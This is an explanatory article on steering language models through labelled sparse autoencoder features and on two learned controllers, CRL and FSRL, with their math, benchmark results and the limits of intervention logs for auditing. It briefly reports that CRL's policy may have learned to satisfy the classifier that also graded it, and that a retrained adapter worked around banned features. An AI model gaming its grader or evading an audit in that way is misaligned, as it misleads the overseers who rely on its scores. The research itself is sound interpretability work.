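# Inspecting the learned controllers that steer language models through interpretable features

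## Steering a language model through labelled features

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes for each piece of text, as it runs. They don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In feature steering, the vector comes from a large dictionary of directions, many of which have a short English label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code".

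The controller determines which of these directions to add, at which point in the text, and how strongly. It can be a fixed setting that a person picked, a two-line rule, or a neural network that learned by trial and error. Every action a neural controller takes has a label, even though the network weights that select it are unlabelled.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last vector to score every token that could come next.

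*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what passes between layers as a residual stream, with one vector per token position. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers below. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory.

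This additive design makes steering possible. The layers communicate by adding vectors to the stream, and a person can steer the model by adding one too. A vector added halfway up the stack stays in the stream for every later layer to read, unless one of them cancels it.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore little reason to expect the 812th number in the vector to mean anything by itself. To steer by meaning, one first has to find meaningful directions in the space.

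### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes one number per dictionary entry:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero. If the sum inside the brackets is 1.7, feature $i$ is active at 1.7; if it is −0.4, the feature is off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from whatever is active:

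$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the residual stream, and from here on "feature" means one of these directions. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$, which discourages having many features active at once. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate.

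In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. The SAEs had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the original vectors. A controller that reads the raw stream can also respond to the unlabelled remainder, which is up to 35% of the variance.

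Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so language models do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which a large model sees 40 snippets of text on which a feature was active, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens and their activation strengths marked. The model then writes a short description of the feature. For one feature that fired on phrases like "forced to retreat" and "circle back", the description began "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The label is scored by how well another model, given only the description, can pick out the texts on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing the labels at about 200 dollars per million features.

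Newer systems test and revise a feature's first label. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use an AI agent that writes test sentences for and against a label, then revises it based on the results. One feature's label changed from "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting" to informal French in that setting, so labels are best read as hypotheses.

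### Adding a feature to the stream

Steering with a feature takes one line of arithmetic. At a chosen layer, replace the activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + c \cdot d$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $c$ the strength. A positive $c$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. To see what this does further up, take a later layer that reads the stream along some direction $r$. Leaving aside the rescaling that transformers apply before each layer, it used to receive $r \cdot x$ and now receives $r \cdot x + c\,(r \cdot d)$. The push reaches each reader in proportion to how far its direction overlaps with $d$. With far more features than dimensions the directions cannot all be at right angles, so a push along one feature also leaks a little into readers that have nothing to do with its label.

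Researchers steered models by adding vectors to their activations before they used SAEs to find those vectors. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added it to the residual stream. Without this change, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult; with it, the model continued with a declaration of love. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small model, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

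Templeton and colleagues steered with SAE features by clamping, which means forcing a feature's activation to a chosen value $v$. This is equivalent to adding $(v - f_i(x))\,d_i$, so the strength depends on how active the feature already was. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also clamped a feature for errors in code. The model predicted an error message for a correct program when the feature was clamped high. When it was clamped to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have had without the bug. The feature's label was based only on texts where the feature was active, yet it also predicted the effect of activating the feature where it had been inactive.

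### From a fixed vector to a controller

The simplest way to use such a direction is to apply it at a constant strength $c$, which still requires choosing the tokens to apply it to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four placements from earlier research: all prompt tokens, only the last prompt token, all output tokens, and all tokens in both the prompt and the output. The maximum steering factor in its experiments was 3 when steering all tokens in both, but 50 or 80, depending on the model, when steering only the last prompt token, so a strength is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens receive it.

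Steering with constant strength also affects tokens that did not need it. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on fluency in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while steering it away from toxic language on ordinary instructions. They used perplexity, which rises as a language model assigns the text lower probability, as a rough gauge of lost fluency.

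| Which tokens receive the push | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| All | 41.2 |
| Half, picked at random | 30.2 |
| Half, picked by a feedback rule | 23.9 |

The feedback rule tends to select tokens where the text has been drifting away from the target. In separate tests that aimed to make the text sound fearful or sad, steering about half the tokens by this rule kept 89 to 92% of the effect of steering them all. The steering direction and strength were the same throughout, so the gain over choosing tokens at random comes from when the rule steers.

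This is a strong case for letting the steering depend on context, but not yet for using a neural network, because the rule is a short formula that its designers wrote by hand. The case for learning a rule rests on settings where nobody knows the right formula or where there are thousands of features to choose between. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) keeps the steering directions fixed and uses a small learned gate at each layer to set the strength from the current activation. Two systems also learn which features to move: Control Reinforcement Learning, by Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), and Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning, by Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025). Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning reached a training loss of 2.58, compared with 5.39 for the best fixed vector tried.

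The features that a controller is able to amplify or suppress are its levers. A learned controller may have tens of thousands of them.

### Policies and reinforcement learning

The vocabulary for describing such a controller comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five components, $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. In a steering problem, these are roughly as follows.

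- A **state** $s \in S$ is the situation at the moment of choice. For a steering controller this is usually the residual-stream vector at one layer for the current token.
- An **action** $a \in A$ is a setting of the levers, for instance "amplify feature 4,071 by 3" or "move nothing".
- The transition rule $P$ gives the next state. Here it is the language model itself, which takes the altered activation, writes a token, and moves on to the next position.
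- The **reward** $R$ is a number that scores the result. It might be 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
- The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

A **policy** is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

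Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. At first the policy picks levers more or less at random. The model writes an answer, and the answer gets a score. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's weights slightly, so that choices followed by better scores than expected become more likely in similar states, and choices followed by worse ones become less likely. After many thousands of rounds the policy may be good at its task. The training never specifies which lever is right at which token, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a person could explain the policy's choices.

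A controller that reads a single layer receives only part of the language model's state, which is called partial observation. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this but treat that part as the whole state, saying that this works well enough in practice.

### Decision trees

A policy need not be a neural network. A decision tree is a policy in the form of nested yes-or-no questions. One starts at the top, answers each question about the current state, and follows the branches down to a leaf, which names the action. Here is an invented tree with three leaves:

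```
Is "names of medicines" active above 1.0?
|-- no:  move nothing
|-- yes: Is "expressions of doubt" active above 0.5?
         |-- no:  amplify "expressions of doubt" by 3
         |-- yes: suppress "numbered lists" by 2
```

Suppose the current token has "names of medicines" at 2.4 and "expressions of doubt" at 0.1. The answer to the top question is yes and the answer to the next is no, so the tree amplifies doubt by 3. A reader can follow these steps by hand, and can also work backwards from an action to find all the conditions that trigger it. For example, the controller adjusts numbered lists only when the text is about medicines and already sounds doubtful.

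Much of a decision tree's clarity comes from testing labelled features. If a tree of the same shape tested whether the 812th coordinate of the residual stream exceeds 0.3, it would be just as easy to follow, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it. Size also matters, because a tree with ten thousand leaves is too large to read.

### Three questions about one log

A controller that works through labelled features can record everything it does in an intervention log, which lists which features it adjusted at each token and by how much. The following log is invented for illustration. A user has asked whether two common painkillers can be taken together, and a neural controller is steering the reply.

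| Step | Lever moved | Strength | Token the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | expressions of doubt | +3 | , |
| 3 | expressions of doubt | +3 | but |
| 4 | numbered lists | −2 | check |

At step 3, the controller applied the feature labelled "expressions of doubt" with strength 3. The log records the feature's number in the dictionary and its strength, so both are reliable unless the logging code has a bug. The label is an interpretation of what that feature represents.

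The four rows are much less help in explaining why the controller moved that lever at that token. They are equally consistent with a controller that adds doubt whenever the topic is medicine, one that adds it after any unqualified "Yes", and one that adds it at the second and third tokens of every reply. These controllers would behave very differently on the next prompt, so someone who has to approve one for use would want to know which it is. To find out, they would have to examine how the policy maps states to actions, including states that never came up in this conversation.

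The model wrote "but" after the push at step 3, though it might have done so anyway. To find out whether the push made a difference, one has to go back to the same point, run the model without the push, and compare the outputs. The feature's label can't replace this test, because a feature can be good at detecting a concept and poor at producing it. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), AI agents searched a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best matched a given concept. The best agent's picks scored 92.91 out of 100 for distinguishing texts with the concept from texts without it, close to the 98.92 scored by features that experts had chosen. On a scale for how much the features brought the concept into generated text, the best agent's picks scored 31.47 and the experts' scored 57.75.

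A push can also affect later steps. Once "but" is in the text, it influences both the model and the controller at step 4, so a different push at step 3 could have changed every later row of the log.

The log directly shows only which feature the controller adjusted. Determining how that adjustment affected the output requires experiments on the language model. The following sections examine the learned controller itself to address why it adjusted a given feature at a given token.

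## Two controllers that learn which features to steer

Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL) and Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL) both attach a trained network to a language model. At each token, the network takes the residual-stream vector from one layer as input and adjusts features from an SAE dictionary. CRL amplifies a single feature per token and learns from whether the model's answer was right. FSRL raises or lowers dozens of features per token and learns from pairs of pre-written answers, one marked as better.

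### How CRL chooses a feature

In their November 2026 version, Cho and colleagues steer Gemma 2 2B with public SAEs that have 16,384 features per layer. Their policy is a network of two layers. Written out, it computes

$$h = \tanh(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad z = W_2 h + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector, which has 2,304 numbers in this model, and $h$ is a hidden vector of the same length. The tanh function squeezes each hidden number into the range from −1 to 1. The vector $z$ holds one score per feature, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities:

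$$\pi(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

During training, the controller samples one feature $i$ from these probabilities and adds its direction to the stream with a positive strength $c$. CRL can therefore amplify features but not suppress them. The chosen feature does not need to be active already.

The network doesn't set the steering strength. Cho and colleagues fix $c$ in advance, at the average size of the feature contributions on examples that the model answered correctly. They also tried three rules that vary the strength from token to token, and all three did 14 to 15 points worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They attribute the drop to a mismatch, because the policy had learned its choices at a constant strength. The exact constant seems to matter less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy peaked at 55.4% with a strength of 50 and stayed above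 52% from 10 to 100.

A policy like this can settle on a few features that happened to work early in training. CRL counters this with Adaptive Feature Masking, which sets the probability of some features to zero regardless of the network's scores. The masked features are not the same every time. This is meant to spread the choices over more of the dictionary while still selecting only one feature per token, which keeps the log easy to read.

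### The critic and PPO

The reward is 1 or 0 on almost every task. On MMLU and GSM8K, the model earns 1 for a correct answer. On the safety tasks, a small classifier decides whether the reply is a refusal, and that decision determines the reward.

An answer to a GSM8K problem can run to 1,024 tokens. The policy picks a feature at each token but gets one reward for the whole answer, so it is hard to tell which picks helped. CRL therefore trains a second network, the critic, to estimate from the residual-stream vector how much reward is still to come. If the critic estimates 0.3 and the answer earns a reward of 1 for being correct, the difference of 0.7 is called the advantage $A$. It determines how strongly to reinforce the choices that led to the answer.

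The updates follow proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method that limits how far the policy can move at once. For each choice, let $r$ be the probability that the updated policy gives it, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. PPO then maximizes

$$\min\big(r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

with $\epsilon = 0.2$ in CRL. If the old policy gave a feature a probability of 0.10 and the advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat from there on. If the advantage is negative, there is nothing to gain from pushing the probability below 0.08. A single lucky answer can't overturn the policy.

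Training on 4,000 examples took about 37 minutes for MMLU and 5.5 hours for GSM8K on one A100, a data-centre GPU. After training, steering does not use the critic, and the policy slows the language model by 8 to 9%.

Each policy serves one task at one layer. When Cho and colleagues applied the MMLU policy to GSM8K, accuracy fell by 10.31 points, while the GSM8K policy barely changed accuracy on MMLU. Anyone using CRL for several tasks would therefore have several networks to inspect.

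### CRL's scores

Besides MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro, the tests include BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, so the unbiased answer is "can't tell", and others contain enough information to answer. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and the score here is the percentage that the model refuses. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a higher score means fewer needless refusals.

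| Task | Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | Gemma 2 2B, CRL | LLaMA 3.1 8B, unsteered | LLaMA 3.1 8B, CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.23 | 55.55 | 61.41 | 62.33 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.30 | 30.44 | 32.13 | 33.16 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.10 | 61.88 | 83.97 | 85.04 |
| BBQ, settled | 75.42 | 76.73 | 90.07 | 90.16 |
| XSTest | 86.35 | 86.98 | 61.27 | 59.37 |
| HarmBench | 44.64 | 50.25 | 0.71 | 6.07 |

The Gemma columns come from a single run per task. In the main results, Gemma's gains were larger on ambiguous BBQ (60.17 to 65.86) and HarmBench (41.46 to 49.12).

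Most of these gains are small, and two of the larger ones should count for less than their size suggests. On MMLU, the unsteered Gemma often replied with an asterisk or a blank instead of A, B, C or D, which counts as wrong. Steering removed these replies, so part of the gain comes from better formatting. On HarmBench, the same classifier supplied the training reward and graded the final test. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may partly have learned to satisfy that classifier. LLaMA still complied with about 94% of the harmful requests after steering.

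Pushing the stream along any feature might change the score. To see how much of the improvement comes from learning, Cho and colleagues compared the policy with simpler ways of picking the feature on Gemma 2 2B.

| How the feature is picked | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.17 | 41.46 |
| At random | 58.36 | 45.35 |
| At random, with the mask | 60.16 | 46.96 |
| Whichever is already most active | 59.94 | 48.03 |
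| Learned policy, no mask | 62.55 | 48.67 |
| Learned policy, with the mask | 65.86 | 49.12 |

The network helps on BBQ, where none of the simple rules improves on the unsteered model and the full system gains 5.69 points, more than half of which appear only when the mask is on. On HarmBench, amplifying the most active feature gains 6.57 points, and the full system gains 7.66. The difference of 1.09 is smaller than the standard deviation across CRL's own training runs (1.59). On this task, a simple rule that needs no interpretation therefore achieves nearly the same gain as the full system.

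### What one feature per token costs

Cho and colleagues limit CRL to one feature at one layer so that any change in the output has one candidate cause at each token. They also built a version that steers all layers at once, with one feature per layer. Its policy multiplies together a separate choice for each layer $\ell$:

$$\pi\big(a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(L)} \mid x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(L)}\big) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \pi^{(\ell)}\big(a^{(\ell)} \mid x^{(\ell)}\big)$$

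Here $a^{(\ell)}$ is the feature chosen at layer $\ell$. Gemma 2 2B refused 87.14% of HarmBench requests with multi-layer steering and 49.12% with single-layer steering. In a separate single-run comparison, where all layers shared one policy network, the rates were 71.43% and 50.25%.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the log of the multi-layer version has 26 entries where the ordinary version's has one. Later entries also depend on earlier ones, because a push at layer 5 changes the vector that the controller receives at layer 6 and so may change its choice there. Anyone measuring the effect of the push at layer 5 would have to decide whether to hold the later choices fixed or let the controller make them again, and the two experiments can give different results.

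Outside refusals, steering at multiple layers made attribution less clear but improved results very little. In the single-run comparison, it scored 55.00 on MMLU, slightly below single-layer steering, and 29.18 on MMLU-Pro, below the unsteered model. Steering only one layer to keep attribution clear therefore seems to reduce performance a lot on some behaviours and hardly at all on others.

### How FSRL sets its levers

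FSRL began as a hackathon project by Ferrao. That version learned by trial and error, as the name suggests. A network adjusted 20 hand-picked features of Llama 3.1 8B while the model played noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, and the share of drawn games rose from 12.8% to 19.2%. For the later paper, Ferrao and colleagues used a whole dictionary of 65,536 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and replaced trial and error with a more direct training method.

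The controller, which they call an adapter, is a single linear layer followed by a soft threshold:

$$z = W_a x + b_a, \qquad v_i = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i| - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ creates a dead zone around zero. With $\tau = 0.1$, a raw value of 0.5 becomes a push of 0.4, a value of −0.5 becomes −0.4, and 0.05 becomes no push at all. The adapter then adds the pushes to the natural feature activations $f$, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds the difference to the stream:

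$$f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(f + v), \qquad x' = x + \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\, d_i$$

The last formula leaves intact whatever part of $x$ the SAE failed to capture. It also means that FSRL can raise any of its 65,536 features but lower only those already active, about 73 on an average token. For example, a push of −0.4 on a feature active at 0.3 lowers it to zero, a real change of −0.3, while the same push on an inactive feature does nothing. A log of FSRL should record $f' - f$ as well as $v$, because a large negative push may have had no effect.

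### Training on preferences

The training data consist of prompts, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. FSRL uses SimPO, a loss function for preference data, and adds a penalty for moving levers:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log p(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log p(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right] - \gamma\right) + \alpha \sum_i |v_i|$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the steered model assigns to an answer given the prompt, $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. Ferrao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 5, so the term inside $\sigma$ is positive only when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is more than 0.5 above the other answer's.

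Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the preferred answer and −1.2 for the rejected one. The bracket is then 0.2, so the term inside $\sigma$ is 2 − 5 = −3 and the preference part of the loss is about 3.05. If the rejected answer's average falls to −1.6, the term becomes +1 and the loss drops to about 0.31.

The final term, with weight $\alpha$, penalizes the total size of the adapter's changes to the features, which encourages it to leave most of them unchanged. The trained adapter changes an average of 95 features per token, about one in 700.

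Every step in this calculation is differentiable, so training can compute how a small change to each weight in $W_a$ would change the loss, without a critic or random exploration. But during training the steered model only assigns probabilities to existing answers and never generates its own.

### A lower loss and worse writing

On held-out pairs, FSRL had a loss of 2.58 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 6.99 for the unsteered model. A model that gave both answers equal probability per token would score about 5.0 with these settings. The unsteered model and the best fixed vector both do worse than that. Ferrao and colleagues describe FSRL's performance as comparable to fine-tuning the whole model on the same data. Full fine-tuning took 93 GB of GPU memory, while training the adapter took about 52 GB. On Gemma 2 9B, FSRL's loss was 2.46.

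However, when generating text, Gemma 2 2B with FSRL solved only 7.05% of GSM8K problems, and the 9B model with FSRL solved none. In Cho and colleagues' transfer tests, the 2B model without steering solved about 41%, though the two test set-ups may differ.

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers a system's answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for length. The 2B model's win rate fell from 8.48% to 0.98%, and the 9B model's fell from 34.71% to 0.20%. The steered models ran words together, as in "Here'sanextensivelist", and scattered formatting marks through their sentences.

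Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter drives features for punctuation and layout to extremes because SimPO, unlike many other preference methods, has no penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. Lowering the learning rate did not help much. The loss fits this explanation, because it rewards a wide gap between two given texts and has no term that detects when the model's own writing becomes incoherent.

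An earlier version of the adapter used a different SAE and allowed activations to go below zero. It changed 360 features per token instead of 95 and had almost the same loss, 2.60, but it scored 44.05% on GSM8K. The sparser version produces a much shorter log but damaged arithmetic far more. The comparison can't show whether sparsity caused the damage, because the two versions also differ in their SAEs and in whether activations can go below zero.

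### How much is left unread

The shapes of each controller's matrices determine its size. In CRL's policy for Gemma 2 2B, $W_1$ has 2,304 × 2,304 weights, or 5.3 million, and $W_2$ has 2,304 × 16,384, or 37.7 million, for a total of about 43 million. Cho and colleagues give 84 million for the policy and critic together, which implies that the two networks are about the same size. FSRL's adapter for the same model has 2,304 × 65,536 weights, or about 151 million. That is more than the entire smallest version of the language model GPT-2, which has 124 million.

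| Controller | Language model | Weights that set the levers | Levers | Levers moved per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | Gemma 2 2B | 43 million | 16,384 | 1 |
| CRL | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 151 million | 32,768 | 1 |
| FSRL | Gemma 2 2B | 151 million | 65,536 | 95 on average |
| FSRL | Gemma 2 9B | 59 million | 16,384 | 58 on average |

These numbers depend far more on the size of the dictionary than on the size of the language model. FSRL's adapter for the 9B model is smaller than its adapter for the 2B model because Ferrao and colleagues paired the larger model with a smaller dictionary.

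However, the raw number of weights overstates how hard FSRL's controller is to inspect. The steering strength for each feature depends on a single row of 2,304 weights, a bias and the threshold, and a reader can study that row alone. In CRL, each feature's score depends on all 2,304 hidden values, each of which depends on the whole input vector, and a feature is selected only if it outscores all the others.

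### Newer work and larger models

Few researchers seem to have followed CRL and FSRL in letting a network choose among labelled features at each token. Most recent methods choose the features beforehand. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) says the usual method is to score every feature with a statistic and keep the top few. It finds this suboptimal and improves on it by also including features with similar representations. *YaPO* (2026) learns a sparse combination of SAE features from preference data, but this produces a steering vector rather than a policy. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) keeps one direction and randomly chooses which tokens receive it.

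Simpler methods are strong baselines for a learned controller. *CorrSteer* (2025), by the three researchers who made CRL, selects features whose activations correlate with correct answers. It reports a gain of 3.3% on MMLU, about the same as CRL's. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that better feature labels make SAE steering much stronger than earlier tests had suggested, but still not fully competitive with prompting.

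All the results for CRL and FSRL come from models released in 2024 with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small and several generations old by the standards of late 2026. Public SAEs exist for newer models too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses one with 32,768 features for Qwen3.5-2B, but that model is no larger. Cho and colleagues say that scaling up CRL would require more efficient architectures, as well as frontier-model SAEs that nobody has published.

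A larger dictionary would also need a larger controller. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. An FSRL adapter for a dictionary of that size would need about 78 billion weights even at the modest width of Gemma 2 2B, roughly thirty times as many as Gemma 2 2B itself has.

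## What a record of interventions shows and what it leaves out

The appeal of controllers like CRL and FSRL rests on an argument that one could call transparency by design. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each lever has a known meaning.
2. The controller can affect the language model only by moving levers.
3. Therefore, someone who reads the intervention log understands how the controller behaves.

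Ferrao and colleagues think that because FSRL has to express its policy through interpretable features, the policy is "a robust and transparent reflection of the optimization pressures" in training. But the features are only partly interpretable, and the policy is only partly confined to them. Even if both premises were wholly true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Still, researchers have learned things from intervention logs that would have been hard to learn any other way.

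### What FSRL revealed about preference training

Developers use preference training to make a model more helpful and honest. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads the change over billions of weights. FSRL instead trains a controller on the same objective to adjust labelled features, so one can check which features it uses.

Ferrao and colleagues used DeepSeek V3, a large language model, to sort tens of thousands of features by their descriptions. They asked it whether each feature concerned alignment, such as ethics, honesty, bias or refusal, and whether it concerned style, such as punctuation, lists, headings or code layout. The sorting cost about 20 dollars.

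On Gemma 2 2B, the adapter cut the share of active features related to alignment by 44% and raised the share related to style by 155%. Frequent adjustments can have little effect, so Ferrao and colleagues then zeroed the adapter's adjustments to one category and measured the training loss again.

| Model | Pushes removed | Features in category | Loss | Rise per 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
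| Gemma 2 2B | none | – | 2.58 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | alignment | 11,143 | 2.63 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 2B | style | 15,391 | 5.12 | 0.165 |
| Gemma 2 2B | both | 26,534 | 5.45 | 0.108 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | – | 2.46 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | alignment | 2,920 | 2.67 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 2 9B | style | 1,889 | 3.21 | 0.397 |
| Gemma 2 9B | both | 4,807 | 4.10 | 0.341 |

Per feature, removing the style pushes raised the loss about 37 times as much as removing the alignment pushes on the 2B model, and between five and six times as much on the 9B model. Without its style pushes, the 2B model's loss was about the same as that of a model with no preference between the two answers.

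DeepSeek's sorting contains errors. One of the researchers sorted a sample of 300 descriptions per category by hand and agreed with 93% of DeepSeek's "style" labels for the 2B model but only 55% of its "alignment" labels. Ferrao and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratios under the worst-case assumption that every wrongly included feature had no effect. The ratio fell to about 22 for the 2B model and 3 for the 9B model, so the finding still holds.

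They then trained new adapters with the style levers disabled. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 56.10 to 60.13 on the 2B model and from 62.08 to 62.80 on the 9B model. The 9B model's AlpacaEval win rate recovered from 0.20% to 5.57%, still far below the unsteered model's. Accuracy on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, fell from 7.05% to 1.97% on the 2B model but rose from zero to 18.57% on the 9B model.

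This is the best evidence so far that logs are useful, because they revealed a specific fault in the training objective, and acting on it repaired part of the damage. But the retrained 9B adapter used other features to nearly the same effect. Its loss was 2.62, close to the original adapter's 2.46, whereas removing the original's style pushes had raised its loss to 3.21. An auditor who bans a set of features should therefore expect the next controller to use others in their place, at least on the larger model. The 2B adapter managed this less well, with a loss of 3.90.

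### Locating errors with CRL

Cho and colleagues use CRL's logs to look for branch points, which are tokens where the text so far is the same but the choice of feature leads to a different outcome. In these experiments the model always writes its most likely next token, so a difference between two runs must come from the steering. They trained one policy for GSM8K at layer 10 and another at layer 20, and describe eight problems that only one of the two got right.

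| Problem | Feature picked at layer 10 | Feature picked at layer 20 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | pronoun references | code formatting | layer 10 |
| Tournament | pronoun references | punctuation cues | layer 10 |
| Speed | emotional relationships | claims and benefits | layer 10 |
| Bus passengers | pronoun references | code formatting | layer 20 |
| Bananas | visual aids | needs identification | layer 20 |
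| Balls | geographic information | combination and formation | layer 20 |
| Subscription prices | legal terminology | uncertainty expressions | layer 20 |
| Pages | programming constructs | questions and inquiries | layer 20 |

In the speed problem, the push on "emotional relationships" led the model to correctly multiply 3 miles per hour by 2. The push on "claims and benefits" led it to divide instead, giving 1.5.

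A branch point narrows the search for an error from a whole answer to one token. But the two runs in each row differ in both layer and feature, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the different result. A cleaner test would hold the layer and strength fixed and change only the feature.

CRL's other diagnostic tool is the critic, which estimates the reward still to come. If a controller does badly on a task but the critic still gives higher estimates to answers that turn out well, value estimation is working and the fault probably lies in how the policy selects features. If the critic gives good and bad answers similar estimates, the policy has been learning from a poor signal. Cho and colleagues diagnose a selection problem on HarmBench, where the critic separates refusals from compliance. They diagnose an estimation problem on MMLU, where the critic gives almost the same values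 to answers that steering corrected and answers it made wrong.

The HarmBench diagnosis was tested by loosening the selection with a weaker mask, more features per token and more exploration during training. Over three training runs, HarmBench refusals rose by an average of 4.2 points. The same change lowered MMLU by 3.2 points and XSTest, the other task with a diagnosed estimation problem, by 0.7.

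That is the predicted pattern, but part of it has a simpler explanation. Changing more features at once steers the model more strongly, and steering at every layer had already raised refusals sharply. Refusals raise HarmBench scores and lower XSTest scores, so a controller that merely caused more refusals would also improve on HarmBench but not on XSTest. No one has yet run the matching experiment of giving MMLU a better critic to see whether its score improves.

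### How much a label predicts

The table of branch points casts doubt on the premise that each steering feature has a known meaning. "Pronoun references" appeared with two correct answers and one wrong one, and "code formatting" with one of each. The label "emotional relationships" gives no reason to expect that feature to help with a speed calculation. Cho and colleagues themselves conclude that labels have limited value for predicting outcomes.

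The tallies for individual features on GSM8K look similar. Answers in which the policy used a feature for the word "vice" changed from wrong to right 11 times and from right to wrong 4 times. For a feature labelled "mathematical expressions or equations", the counts were 1 and 10. These numbers call for some caution because a long answer involves many features, each of which gets credit for the result, and a split of 11 to 4 will turn up by chance if one looks through enough features.

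When an experiment steers with only one feature, the effect can be attributed to that feature. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, looked for features that would make Gemma 2 9B write in lowercase. The two best candidates had labels related to things like audio and punctuation. Steering with either one produced lowercase text in more than 91% of cases, compared with 80% when the prompt asked for it. Xie also found three features whose labels mentioned JSON, a data format. Steering with them one at a time produced valid output in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of cases.

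Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation based on the difference between detecting a concept and producing it. They measured the two separately. They projected each feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to get a list of tokens that the feature should promote. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score is how much amplifying the feature raises the listed tokens in the model's next prediction.

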